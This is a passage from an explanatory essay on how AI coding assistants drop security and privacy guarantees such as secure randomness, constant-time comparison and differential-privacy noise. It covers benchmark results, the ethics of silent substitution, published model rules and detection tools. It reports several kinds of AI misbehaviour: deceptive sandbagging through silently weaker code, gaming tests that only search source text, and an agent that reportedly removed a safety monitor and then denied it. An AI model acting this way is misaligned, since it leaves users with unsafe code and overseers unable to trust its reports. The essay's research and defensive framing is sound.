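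In the comparison of Python functions described earlier, code from all three models had more findings of weak randomness than the human-written code. Imitation doesn't easily explain this either, because a model that faithfully imitated the human code would have about the same rate. But models also learn from tutorials and forum answers, which may use `random` more freely than finished projects do.

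Desfontaines suggests that models may do worse on the parts of a project that protect privacy because correct examples of differential privacy are rare. Textbook theory seems easier for them to learn, since GPT-5 got a near-perfect score on the textbook questions in DPrivBench.

### Checks that only run the code

Coding agents often test a change by running the program. Desfontaines describes agents that make a small edit and rerun the whole script in ten configurations to confirm that the output is bit-for-bit identical. This catches many bugs, but Desfontaines calls it "almost entirely useless" for privacy flaws, because finding those requires thinking like an attacker. The check can even do harm, because a program that draws fresh noise can pass only if the agent uses a fixed random seed or removes the noise.

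In the October benchmark, taking more steps did not generally make the code more secure. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and had the highest joint pass rate, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many and did worse. An agent can also test thoroughly and still miss the problem, as Kimi-K3 did when it ran 33 checks on its settings importer without trying a malicious file.

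But running code can help with other kinds of weakness. When Patir and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini access to files and a command line through the Codex agent, its joint pass rate on the short tasks rose from 60.5 to 91.6 percent. The agent wrote more working programs, and a larger share of them were secure. On web applications, the rate rose only from 34.2 to 41.8 percent. An agent can find some flaws, such as command injection, by trying a hostile input, but no single input reveals that a token is predictable or that the noise is too small. Weak checking lets a flaw survive but doesn't explain why the model wrote it.

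### Guarantees lost in revision

A model can also remove a guarantee from code that already has it. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs that scanners and expert reviewers had found secure. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row without human review. The researchers repeated this with four kinds of instruction and counted the distinct vulnerabilities that appeared:

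| Instruction | Vulnerabilities | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| Improve the code (no further detail) | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

The study's best-known result is a 37.6 percent increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The baseline for this increase is unclear. It can't be the original programs, because they had no known vulnerabilities and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. GPT-4o is also obsolete, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

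In a function that checked login tokens, GPT-4o's first revision added a cache, which opened a timing side channel because a cache can return a result faster for a token it has seen before. In another program, GPT-4o simplified the database queries and removed the mechanism that kept user input separate from commands. Even when asked to improve security, it often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions or chose poor sources of randomness.

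*Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (Chong, Yao and Neamtiu, 2024) found that GPT-4o, when asked to fix security problems, could introduce them into files that had none. Revising a program for security can also stop it from working correctly. When Patir and colleagues had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticise and rewrite its own code, 95.8 percent of the working programs were secure, but the functional pass rate fell from 84.9 to 59.7 percent. In one case, the model switched to a stronger encryption mode, and the required decryption method couldn't read the output.

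In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as well. They used 24 Python and Java programs and again asked for ten revisions. With GPT-4o, 43.7 percent of the 96 sequences ended with more scanner warnings than they began with. The figures for GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were 10.5, 6.2 and 4.2 percent. These three figures include only high and critical warnings, so they don't show how much the newer models improved.

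In one of these sequences, a request to "simplify the code" led the model to delete a function called `validate_user_input`. The database queries still had a second protection, so neither of two scanners raised a warning. Much of the code that protects a guarantee looks just as unnecessary to anyone who judges it by its output. The dummy hash in Django's login and the clipping of large hospital bills are obvious candidates for removal when a model is simplifying a program or speeding it up.

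Accepting only revisions that passed the tests didn't prevent such losses. A reviewing model, Claude Opus 4.5, found more hidden security problems at the end than at the start in 22.9 percent of sequences with this rule and in 12.5 percent without any rule. If each figure covers 96 sequences, that is 22 against 12, a difference that could be due to chance. With a rule that rejected revisions that added scanner warnings, the figure was 20.8 percent. In Chen and colleagues' data, models changed about 71,300 lines with the scanner rule and 72,000 without any rule, which doesn't support their suggestion that models attempt larger changes when they treat a clean scan as sufficient.

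A question alone can cause a model to make a harmful revision, without a failed test or a request for a change. The evidence here is a single anecdote, in which a naive question from Desfontaines led a model to replace correct privacy code, apparently because it took the question as evidence of a mistake.

### Guarantees lost in translation

Translating a program into another language can remove a guarantee because functions with similar names may have different security properties. Suppose the clinic moves a PHP program that generates six-digit login codes to Python:

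```text
PHP:     $code = random_int(100000, 999999);
Python:  code = random.randint(100000, 999999)
```

PHP's `random_int` and Python's `random.randint` both return a whole number in a given range, but only `random_int` uses a secure generator. In Python, `secrets.randbelow(900000) + 100000` keeps the guarantee of `random_int(100000, 999999)`, but it looks less like the original.

*When Code Crosses Borders* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often translation introduces vulnerabilities. Five models translated files from Java, PHP, C and C++ into Python, Go and Rust. When the original code contained a fix for a known type of vulnerability, between 28.6 percent (Qwen2.5-Max) and 45.0 percent (GPT-4o mini) of the translations introduced a vulnerability. Not all of these losses would be silent, because only 63 percent of all translations functioned like the original.

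The most common mistake in code that protects databases was leaving out the secure library function, which accounted for 43.7 percent of errors in that code. Some translations replaced Java's `PreparedStatement`, which keeps user input separate from the command, with string concatenation. Translations from C and C++ into Rust did better, with an average failure rate of 18.2 percent, partly because Rust prevents many memory errors by design. The study did not cover weak randomness or timing, so it gives no failure rate for cases like the clinic's login codes.

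A general security instruction reduced the number of introduced vulnerabilities by 25.4 percent for GPT-4o mini and 11.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Giving the models expert analyses of similar mistakes reduced the number by about a third for both. The models therefore benefited from specific knowledge as well as from a reminder.

Conventional translation tools have similar problems. Compilers can undo constant-time code, and *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault in decompilers, which turn a compiled program back into readable code. A decompiler can remove a timing leak from the readable version, so a checking tool finds no leak there even though the compiled program still has one.

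### Not knowing, not attending and choosing the weaker method

A model that uses `random` to generate a reset token may not know that the generator is predictable, or it may know this but not think of it while writing the code. It may also consider the secure method and knowingly choose the weaker one.

The models tested knew most common security rules, so ignorance is not the main cause of these substitutions. Patir and colleagues asked four models 6,382 questions about 456 secure coding rules, and the models' average scores ranged from 86 to 97 percent. But two of them, the original Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, had joint pass rates of only 41.2 and 60.5 percent on the short tasks. Knowledge still matters, since among ten models compared, those with higher scores tended to write more code that both worked and was secure.

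Lack of knowledge is a more plausible explanation for mistakes in differential privacy. GPT-4o received a list of common mistakes with worked examples, but ten of its 15 programs were still wrong. If the model had only needed a reminder to account for privacy, it should have done better.

Blain and Noiseux tested whether inattention explained the flaws by asking models to review their own faulty programs for security. The models labelled 70 of the 89 programs vulnerable, which suggests that they could recognise flaws they had failed to avoid. But all 89 programs were faulty, so a model that labelled every program vulnerable would have scored 100 percent.

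Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked inside the models instead. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for pairs of secure and insecure programs. Subtracting the average for insecure code from the average for secure code gave a direction v that represents security:

v = mean(secure) − mean(insecure)

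Comparing new activations with v showed that models often represented code as insecure while writing it. Adding a multiple of v to the activations made the models write more secure code, which suggests that this representation can influence what they write. Most of the published analysis uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and the largest current models may work differently.

Wendlinger and colleagues describe the models as "aware" of the flaws, but their results don't show that a model weighed two methods and chose the worse one. A model could have an internal signal that code resembles insecure examples without that signal affecting any decision. The other experiments have the same limitation, because a model that isn't thinking about security and one that knowingly takes a shortcut could both pass a quiz, recognise the flaw in a review and improve after a reminder.

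Kimi-K3's dismissal of its own test results comes closest to a knowing choice because the model had noticed the problem, but it may have sincerely misjudged how serious the problem was. A model's stated reasons are also weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. *Decalage* (2026), a study comparing small models' statements about security with the code they write, cites earlier research in which explanations systematically misrepresented the cause of a model's answer. In Blain and Noiseux's main experiment, the models had little opportunity to explain themselves because their instructions asked for code without commentary.

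The evidence can therefore often separate ignorance from the other two causes, but it can't reliably separate inattention from choice. Researchers could try to separate those two by making the secure method inconvenient. For example, they could ask a model for an unpredictable token on a system where `secrets` fails with an error and on one where it works, then compare the results. A model that tries `secrets` first and switches to `random` only after the error has at least considered the secure method.

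## When a substitution breaks the user's instruction

An assistant can break an instruction through ignorance or inattention as well as by choice. Whether it has done so depends on what the user asked for. Suppose the clinic's manager types one of these requests into a coding assistant:

| What the request contains | Example about random numbers | Example about patient data |
|---|---|---|
| The method or guarantee by name | "Use a secure generator for the reset tokens" | "Publish the counts with ε = 1" |
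| A purpose that needs a guarantee | "Make a password-reset link" | "Publish the counts, but nobody should be able to tell who was a patient" |
| Neither | "Show the staff photos in random order" | "Plot last year's visits for our staff meeting" |

If a manager specifies a secure generator for links and the assistant uses Python's `random` instead, the assistant has not followed the instruction, even if the links work. All 15 programs that GPT-4o wrote for a stated ε of 1 also failed to follow the instruction.

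The manager asked for a reset link without mentioning randomness, and may not know that random number generators differ. One way to decide what the request implies is to imagine telling the manager, "A stranger can work out another patient's reset link." If the manager would reply that the job isn't finished, the purpose of the request implied the guarantee. Merely preferring the stronger version isn't enough, because almost everyone prefers more security when it has no downside.

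This test is less conclusive in some of the cases described earlier. If a password check reveals which accounts have no usable password by refusing them quickly, the person who asked for it might or might not call it unfinished. LocalAI's owner would surely object to outsiders reading the list of user accounts, but a model couldn't know which folders the owner wanted to open. The model could still have pointed out that the code would read any file on the server.

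With the staff photos there is no guarantee to lose, so the assistant has no reason to mention the generator at all.

A method the user names can also conflict with the user's purpose. If the manager writes "make the reset tokens with `random.getrandbits`", following the instruction literally produces predictable tokens. Quietly using `secrets` instead would be safer, but it would override a choice the manager may have made for a reason, such as having tests that rely on a fixed seed. The assistant should explain the problem and offer `secrets`.

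### The argument for supplying the guarantee or admitting its absence

The case against silent substitution has four premises:

1. People who ask for a protective method, or for something that needs one, usually want what the method guarantees.
2. Code can produce similar outputs without the guarantee.
3. The user can't discover the difference by running the code.
4. An assistant should not let a user believe that the code does what they asked when it has good reason to think otherwise.

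If all four are true, the assistant has to supply the guarantee or tell the user that it hasn't.

Users sometimes need a specific method even when they don't need the protection it provides. A lecturer who wants to show the shape of Laplace noise on a slide needs that noise, even though there is nobody to protect. A programmer who doesn't care about timing might ask for constant-time comparison only because an auditor's checklist requires it. Using plain `==` would still break the instruction, since the checklist requires the method itself.

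The clinic's three replacement lines show that code can lose a guarantee and still produce similar outputs. Running the code won't reveal the loss, but some users also read it. A security engineer who reviews every line would notice `random` in a token function at once, but could easily miss code that exceeds its privacy budget, as most of the students trained to look for this error did.

The argument depends on its last premise, which is a moral claim and applies only to what the assistant has reason to suspect. If the assistant wrongly treats its noise as sufficient, it can't disclose that the noise is too small, but it can tell the user that it hasn't verified the guarantee. For differential privacy, that would often be accurate.

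### Objections

People leave most of their requirements unstated, whether or not the requirements concern security. The manager never asked for different patients to get different reset tokens, but nobody would accept a service that sent everyone the same one. A programmer therefore can't defend an insecure reset link by replying that the user never asked for security, though that is a good answer for the staff photos.

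The objection does have merit when a protection changes what the user gets. An assistant can use a secure generator without asking, because it produces tokens of the same length with almost no extra computation. Privacy noise, however, alters the published figures. If the manager asks only for a page of patient counts, an assistant that adds noise unasked makes the counts less accurate, perhaps for a reader who needs exact ones. The assistant should instead mention the risk of publishing exact counts and let the manager choose.

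Sometimes the missing method makes no difference because nobody could exploit its absence. If the clinic compares hashes of random tokens, an early exit reveals nothing useful. If the manager asked only for a safe reset link, an assistant that uses `==` there has still delivered what the request implies. But if the manager asked for constant-time comparison by name, the assistant has departed from the instruction, and the manager may be planning to reuse the function elsewhere.

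An assistant may also be wrong about what attackers can do, because it often sees only part of a system and the rest can change. The appointment numbers described earlier were harmless until someone built a page that accepted them instead of a login. A short explanation, such as "I used `==` because both values are hashes of random tokens", lets the user check the reasoning.

Calling something a prototype lowers expectations. The user can give up a guarantee, and "just get the page working for a demo tomorrow" may do so for anything that takes days to build, such as privacy accounting across several departments. The deadline is a poor reason to generate tokens with `random`, because a secure version takes no longer to write. The clinic may also put the demo online a month later, when no one would notice from its behaviour that the tokens are predictable.

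Constant warnings are a more serious problem because people stop reading messages that rarely matter to them. In the study described earlier, if ChatGPT had added a warning to every conversation about random numbers, fewer than one warning in 170 would have concerned a confirmed weakness.

Code calls for a warning only when it lacks a guarantee that the user requested or clearly needed. Code that uses random numbers to shuffle photos doesn't need one, and neither does code that supplies the guarantee. The standard caveat that "this code may not be suitable for production" is worth dropping, because it appears under good and bad code alike and doesn't tell the user what is missing.

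### Hard cases

A card game can use the same line, `random.shuffle(deck)`, whether people play for fun or for money. In a game among friends, a player would gain little from the effort of predicting the cards. But a user who asks for a poker site where people play for money is also asking for the cards to be dealt fairly.

Suppose the site shuffles each deck from a new 32-bit seed. In Texas hold 'em, each player has two private cards and all players share up to five more. A player who has seen five cards can test all 4.3 billion seeds and will find about 14 wrong seeds that also fit those cards. After the sixth card, the expected number of wrong seeds falls to 0.3, so the player usually knows everyone's hand with two rounds of betting left.

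Many games fall in between, such as one with play money that players trade outside the site. An assistant that doesn't know which kind it is building can write `secrets.SystemRandom().shuffle(deck)`, which only makes one line of code longer. That won't work for a game that needs to replay old deals from a seed, so in that case the assistant should ask what is at stake.

On a platform with no secure generator, code can't satisfy both "use a secure generator" and "make it work everywhere", and only the user can decide which to give up. Until the user decides, code for a reset token should stop with an error, as with wallet keys, because the error will appear wherever a secure generator is missing. If the code falls back to `random` instead, the assistant may tell the programmer, but the person who later installs the program on a server without a secure generator probably won't know.

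A privacy prototype that runs on synthetic data can still reveal information about real patients if a program generated the data from their records. If someone invented the records, there is nobody to protect, but a user who asks for a program that satisfies ε = 1 should still get one, and a program without noise doesn't satisfy ε = 1 on any data. If the manager instead writes, "Leave the noise out for now so that I can check the totals," then leaving it out follows the instruction, and the assistant only has to make sure that nobody mistakes this version for the finished one.

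"Add a little noise" may have nothing to do with privacy. On a chart where many points overlap, it means shifting them slightly so that readers can see them all. For patient counts on a public page, the manager probably wants to protect patients, and almost any random number would satisfy the words without doing so. "A little" may also conflict with that aim. If the manager wants Laplace noise to stay within 1 of zero in 95 percent of runs, then for a count

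e^(−ε) = 0.05, and so ε = ln 20 ≈ 3

At that level, as shown earlier, the guarantee no longer limits a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of absent people. The assistant could propose a noise scale of 2 and explain that this gives ε = 0.5 for each count if every patient appears at most once, and that about one count in twelve will be off by more than 5. The manager can judge that trade-off without knowing the theory.

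In the last case, the manager asks for the median age of the clinic's patients using a particular differential privacy library, but the library offers only counts and sums, so the assistant writes its own median function. One reason to name an established library is that other people have checked it for mistakes such as gaps in floating-point noise. The new function hasn't had that review, even if it is correct. Ben Nadel's hand-written comparison, which failed on an accented letter, shows how easily a small replacement can go wrong.

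Here the assistant could use the library to get a noisy count of patients in each age band, then find the band where the running total passes half the overall count. Finding the band is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. If there is no way to do the task with the library, the assistant should tell the manager before writing a replacement.

### What counts as disclosure

Disclosure works if it explains what could happen and reaches the person who can decide before they rely on the code. "Used a simplified token generator" is true but would mean nothing to the clinic's manager. A better version is, "Someone who requests about 160 reset links could work out another patient's link, so don't put this online yet."

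When finished code is missing a guarantee, the agent should say so in both a code comment and its final summary. The comment helps whoever edits the file next, including another coding agent, but not a manager who never opens it. A line near the top of the summary is more likely to reach the manager. But people seldom keep such summaries, so a programmer who takes over the project next year would need the comment.

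Asking first is better when the choice is hard to reverse or the assistant has no sensible default. For example, nobody can withdraw exact counts once they are published and readers have copied them. Asking is also better when choosing the amount of noise, which trades the accuracy of the figures against the privacy of the patients. But an agent that works overnight and stops at the first doubt will leave the work unfinished until morning. It can instead finish the rest, leave the publishing step switched off, and put the question first in its summary.

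Disclosing a substitution doesn't always make up for failing to do what the user asked. If `secrets` is available, an agent that uses `random` instead and says so has been honest but has still done the job badly.

An agent's report of a substitution must also be true. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions an OpenAI agent that, according to the company, removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A user who relies on an agent's summary would have no way to tell if it was false.

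### Functions with false names

Suppose an assistant puts `random.getrandbits(128)` inside a function called `secure_token()`. A programmer who calls the function elsewhere in the project will reasonably but wrongly assume from its name that strangers can't predict its result.

Wrongly putting "secure" in a function's name is worse than using a neutral name. A reviewer who sees `make_token()` has a reason to look inside, and the word "secure" removes that reason. Labels and tests can mislead in the same way. The program in the student study labelled its results "with epsilon = 1.0", for example, and a test called `test_constant_time` would mislead if it checked only whether two strings match.

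A function's name can be false without being a lie, since lying requires knowing that the statement is false. The name of JSBN's `SecureRandom()` became misleading only when browsers no longer had the secure source it called. Someone who relies on a false name faces the same risk whether or not it was a lie. If the assistant can't make the function secure, it should choose an accurate name such as `predictable_token()`, so that the warning also appears everywhere the function is called.

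### OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI updated its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations "their instructions don't explicitly address".

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises how the updated Spec handles implied requirements. The model should follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions, cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can, and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. This favours giving the manager unpredictable tokens. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, which favours asking before adding noise to the clinic's figures.

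A model that silently substitutes code without the guarantee the user asked for acts against two of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec, honesty and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does and is uncertain about, and care includes following professional norms and doing work people can rely on.

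Mowshowitz quotes a passage criticising a model that follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval". Code that passes the tests but lacks its security or privacy guarantee fits that description well. The passage isn't specifically about code, but it is the closest one Mowshowitz quotes to the problem of code that only appears to satisfy a request.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise two rules for agents from September 2025 as staying within an agreed scope, like a consultant working for a client, and controlling and communicating side effects. Replacing a library that the user chose could easily exceed the agreed scope. It is less clear whether a guarantee lost during a revision is a side effect in OpenAI's sense, because the summary calls for disclosure of irreversible actions and a programmer can restore a deleted line. Mowshowitz reports, with regret, that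 the October update lets users override the side-effects rule, which nobody could override before.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which is central to how Anthropic trains its Claude models, says Claude should attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. If Claude meets an obstacle such as a failed test during a long task, Anthropic would much rather it report that it sees no way to do the task as specified than bypass a standard or safeguard.

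The passage on lower-quality work leads to nearly the same conclusion as the argument above. As Mowshowitz quotes it in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should help as well as it can or "make any ways in which it is failing to do so clear". This rules out deceptive sandbagging, which means intentionally giving a worse response while implying that it is the best available. A model would violate this rule if it knowingly replaced `secrets` with `random` and didn't tell the user. If it never thought about predictability, it would not be breaking the rule, though it would still fall short of the user's unstated standards.

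Both documents state aims, and Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In the October benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol's joint pass rate nearly doubled when the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, which supports that admission for implied requirements. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers, which gives a model little help with difficult cases. The manager's reset link is an easy case under either company's rules, but a request for a median from a library that offers only counts and sums is harder.

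## Ways to detect and prevent the loss of a guarantee

A model's report can't include a missing guarantee that the model didn't detect, so users also need checks that don't depend on that report. Each guarantee needs a check designed for it.

### Rules that flag weak random numbers

A static scanner examines a program's code without running it, and its simplest rule against weak randomness is a list of forbidden functions. Microsoft's *Do not use insecure randomness* describes a rule that produces a warning whenever a program calls any method of `System.Random`, an ordinary random number generator. The rule applies to password code and games alike, although Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute considers ordinary generators acceptable in games and unit tests. The rule is off by default in .NET 10, a recent version of Microsoft's programming platform.

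Sonar, a company that makes code scanners, has classed calls to ordinary random number generators as "security hotspots". The scanner marks the line containing the call, and a person decides whether the number has to be unpredictable.

CodeQL tries to settle that question automatically by looking for a path from a weak generator to a sensitive value. For JavaScript, CodeQL's *Module InsecureRandomness* lists two places where such a path can end, a cryptographic key and a "sensitive write". CodeQL can also recognise sensitive data by name. CodeQL's *Predicate HeuristicNames::nameIndicatesSensitiveData* describes text patterns that match suspicious names and skip those that suggest the data are already hashed or encrypted. Names can mislead, as in this example:

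```javascript
const password = "clinic" + Math.random();
const ref = "clinic" + Math.random();
```

If the clinic uses both values to protect accounts, both are unsafe, but a rule that relies on names may report only the first. CodeQL's rule for Go, *Use of insufficient randomness as the key of a cryptographic algorithm*, is narrower. It concerns cryptographic keys, so it could miss a weak reset token.

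Andersson and Monperrus (2026), in *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, ran four scanners on 328 Go projects that depend on cryptography. The scanners gave very different numbers of warnings about weak randomness:

| Scanner | Method | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gosec | Matches function calls against a list | 2,517 |
| Snyk Code | Proprietary | 17 |
| CodeQL | Follows numbers from the ordinary generator to cryptographic functions | 14 |
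| Gopher | Follows values through the program | 0 |

CodeQL failed to analyse 27 of the projects and Gopher failed on 75, but these failures can't explain such large differences. Nobody knows how many of the 2,517 warnings are justified, because there was no list of real faults to compare them with. The researchers checked samples of warnings by hand for three other types of mistake, but not for this one.

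Some warnings are correct but not worth acting on. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (2022) calls these "effective false positives" and gives the example of a broken hash function in code where security isn't at stake. Gosec averages almost eight warnings per project, enough that programmers learn to ignore them. But Andersson and Monperrus describe a real vulnerability in Go code. A security plugin for the Caddy web server generated one-time login values with Go's ordinary random number generator, so attackers could predict them.

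The clinic could use both kinds of rule. It could ban Python's `random` outright in the folder that handles accounts, where most warnings would matter, and elsewhere use a rule that follows values through the code.

### Tests that a comment can fool

Projects can also write their own security tests, and a careless one is easy to satisfy without fixing anything:

```python
def test_token_is_secure():
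    assert "secrets.token_hex" in open("reset.py").read()
```

This test searches the source code for the right function name, so it accepts the following lines:

```python
# Replaces secrets.token_hex(16)
token = f"{random.getrandbits(128):032x}"
```

Wu and colleagues had to exclude tests that only search the source code for a function name from the October 2026 benchmark. A coding agent could pass such a test without intending to cheat, by leaving a comment that names the function it replaced. Ignoring comments is not enough, because a program can call `secrets.token_hex` and then not use the result.

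A better test makes use of a difference in how the two generators behave. Setting the seed of Python's `random` makes its output repeat, but it has no effect on `secrets`:

```python
def test_token_ignores_seed():
    random.seed(1)
    first = make_token()
    random.seed(1)
    second = make_token()
    assert first != second
```

The clinic's replacement line fails this test every time, and the original fails it with a probability of 1 in 2^128. Passing the test doesn't prove that a token is unpredictable. For example, a token from NumPy's ordinary generator would pass, because that generator has a separate seed. But the test takes only a few lines of code, and it catches the most likely substitution.

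### Statistical tests of running time

A timing test runs a function many times and checks whether its running time depends on the input. The best-known tool is dudect, which Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede presented in *Dude, Is My Code Constant Time?* in 2017. It times the function on two classes of input and compares them with Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

For each class, m is the average time, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of timings. The denominator estimates how much the difference between the averages would vary by chance. If there is a real difference, t grows with the square root of the number of timings; otherwise it stays small however long the test runs. With a difference of 1 nanosecond and a standard deviation of 50 nanoseconds, t is typically about 1.4 after 10,000 timings of each class and 14 after a million.

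Some researchers treat a t value above 4.5 as evidence of a leak, while dudect's documentation uses 10 as the point where a leak is very likely. In the examples Reparaz and colleagues give there, `memcmp`, C's standard comparison function, reached a t value of 1,271 after 370,000 timings. A constant-time comparison was still at 2.78 after 70 million timings. A cryptographic function with a deliberate leak scored 0.36 after 10,000 timings but passed 10 after about 20,000, so a shorter test would have missed the leak.

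The choice of input classes matters as much as the number of timings. For the clinic's token check, a tester could use the correct token as one class and random tokens as the other. A digit-by-digit comparison takes longer on the correct token because it runs to the end. If both classes were random tokens, the comparison would stop at the first digit in 15 out of 16 cases in each class, and no number of timings would reveal a difference. *FreeSBee* (2026), which tests encryption code on a small processor, repeats its measurements with several fixed inputs because some show a leak sooner than others.

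For Django's password check, the two classes would have to be accounts with no usable password and usernames that don't exist. The missing dummy hash would then show up almost immediately, but only someone who already suspected the leak would think of those classes.

Testers can check that a test works by including code they know is faulty. The timing tests in *Zirah* (2026), which describes a device for making digital signatures, include a deliberately leaky comparison that stops at the first differing byte. If the test doesn't detect that leak, its other results mean little. For one type of processor, the project also looks for leaks without timing the code, by searching the compiled code for division instructions, whose running time depends on the numbers involved.

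*SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola et al., 2025) describes leaks that dudect can miss because it compares averages, such as when two inputs take the same time on average but one input's timing varies more. Dudect can also raise false alarms because the usual formula assumes independent measurements, while each measurement leaves data in the processor's cache that affects the next one. And with enough timings, any test of exact equality will report a difference too small for an attacker to use.

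SILENT accounts for dependence between measurements and lets the tester choose the smallest timing leak to report. Its developers tried it on KyberSlash, a leak of about 20 clock cycles in an encryption program, or about 7 nanoseconds on a 3-gigahertz processor. SILENT reported the leak when the threshold was one cycle but not when it was 100 nanoseconds. A clinic worried only about remote attackers might choose the higher threshold, but a company whose programs share a computer with strangers' programs should not.

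A passed timing test applies only to the compiled program and the processor that the tester used. Reparaz and colleagues give an example that leaked when compiled without optimisation but showed no leak in a few million timings when optimised. Trail of Bits' *constant time testing* recommends formal verification for anyone who needs to prove there are no leaks. Dunsche and colleagues cite a developer survey in which over 60 percent of participants reported using no tools for checking constant-time code, and many blamed poor usability or maintenance.

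### Black-box privacy audits

A black-box audit of differential privacy tests whether an attacker who sees only the output can tell two neighbouring datasets apart. The formula from the audit of shuffled training also works for the clinic's counts.

Suppose the program states an ε of 0.5 but adds noise with a scale of 1 instead of 2, so its real ε is 1. A tester runs it many times on a file with 412 asthma patients and on a copy with 411. The attack is to guess "412" whenever the published number is 413 or more. This happens in 30.3 percent of runs on the first file (correct guesses) and 11.2 percent on the second (false alarms), so

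ε ≥ ln(0.303/0.112) ≈ 1

The tester can only estimate these percentages and has to allow for chance. With 10,000 runs on each file and 95 percent confidence intervals, the audit would typically show that ε is at least 0.9, which contradicts the stated 0.5. With 100 runs on each file, it would typically show only that ε is at least about 0.2, so the faulty program would pass.

A poor attack also weakens the result. If the tester guessed "412" for every published number of 412 or more, they could prove only 0.83, even with unlimited runs. The tester also needs a revealing pair of datasets. Researchers have built tools to help find good tests. DP-Finder treats the search as an optimisation problem, and DP-Sniper trains a classifier to tell the outputs apart.

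*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems with auditing programs that have many steps. An audit can need an impossibly large number of runs, and a failed audit doesn't show which step is wrong.

### Recording and replaying a private program

Cebere and colleagues developed a tool called Re:cord-play that needs only two runs. Damien Desfontaines, the consultant who reviewed AI-written privacy code, is one of the paper's authors. The tool assumes that the functions that add noise are correct and checks how the rest of the program uses them. A programmer marks those functions once, and the test then has three steps:

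1. **Record.** The program runs on one dataset. At each noise function, the tool logs the function's settings, the declared sensitivity, the exact number that goes in, the noisy number that comes out, and the state of the random generator.
2. **Replay.** The program runs on a neighbouring dataset. The tool logs the new exact numbers, but each noise function returns the noisy number from the first run.
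3. **Compare.** The tool reports a fault if the program called different noise functions or used different settings, or if the two exact numbers differ by more than the declared sensitivity.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Erb and Fitzsimons give the example of a program that doubles a count, like NIST's faulty program. The number that goes into the noise function is 6 with three records and 8 with four. The declared sensitivity is 1 but the numbers differ by 2, so Re:cord-play reports a fault at that function. It detects the fault without looking at the noise, while NIST's ten outputs from each program could not establish it.

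The noisy numbers have to stay the same in both runs because later steps may depend on them. Suppose the clinic's program privately picks the most common diagnosis and then publishes a noisy count for it. With fresh noise, the first run might pick asthma and the second diabetes, and the exact counts could then differ by 30 even if the program is correct. If the replay reuses the first result, both runs count asthma patients, and only a mistake in the program can make the two counts differ by more than a single patient could change them.

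The programmer can also mark any other value that should be the same in both runs, using a function called `ensure_equality`. The clinic's third replacement line shows why this is important:

```python
published = count
ensure_equality(published=published)
```

This program never calls a noise function, so without the second line the tool would have nothing to compare and report no fault. With that line, the tool finds 412 in one run and 411 in the other. In the original program, the published number comes from the recorded noisy result and is the same in both runs.

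If the noise functions are also in doubt, an extended version called Re:cord-play-sample runs each of them thousands of times on the two recorded inputs. It estimates the privacy loss of each function and combines the estimates into an ε for the whole program. Testing the functions separately takes far fewer runs than a black-box audit of a long program.

### Faults in privacy libraries

Cebere and colleagues used these tools to audit 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. The table lists the faults they describe:

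| Library and method | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK, covariance | Used the raw data after making a sanitised copy | One extreme record can change the result without limit |
| SmartNoise SQL, privacy accountant | Left out a logarithm | Overstates the privacy loss |
| Synthcity, PrivBayes | Noise scale can become zero | Publishes exact values |
| Synthcity, PrivBayes | Compared an exact private score with a threshold | The program's next step reveals information about the score |
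| Diffprivlib, linear regression | Used a column's lower limit in place of its upper limit | Too little noise, or none |
| Diffprivlib, logistic regression | Read the list of categories from the private data | Reveals whether anyone belongs to a rare category |
| Private-PGM, JAM | Sensitivity set too low | Too little noise |
| MOSTLY AI | Counted the budget for two noisy steps only once | Real ε can be twice the reported one |
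| MOSTLY AI | Let raw data decide which steps to run, in two places | The choice of steps reveals information |
| Opacus, DP-SGD | Calculated the batch size from the exact number of records | Reveals information about the dataset's size |
| dpmm, PrivBayes and AIM | Read the range of values from the private data | One extreme record can change the range |

The SmartNoise SDK fault is a single wrong name. In simplified form:

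```python
newdata = censor_data(data)
newdata = fill_missing(newdata)
result = covariance(data)        # should be newdata
```

The program then adds noise suited to the sanitised data. This has the same effect as the clinic's unclipped hospital bills, but the mistake is harder to spot because a reviewer would see the sanitising step where it should be.

Synthcity's PrivBayes creates artificial records that resemble real ones. It calculates the noise scale as 2(d − K)/(nε), where d is the number of columns, K limits how many other columns each column can depend on, n is the number of records, and ε is the privacy parameter. If a user sets K equal to d, the scale is zero for any ε. The program still produces plausible records because it builds them from exact statistics.

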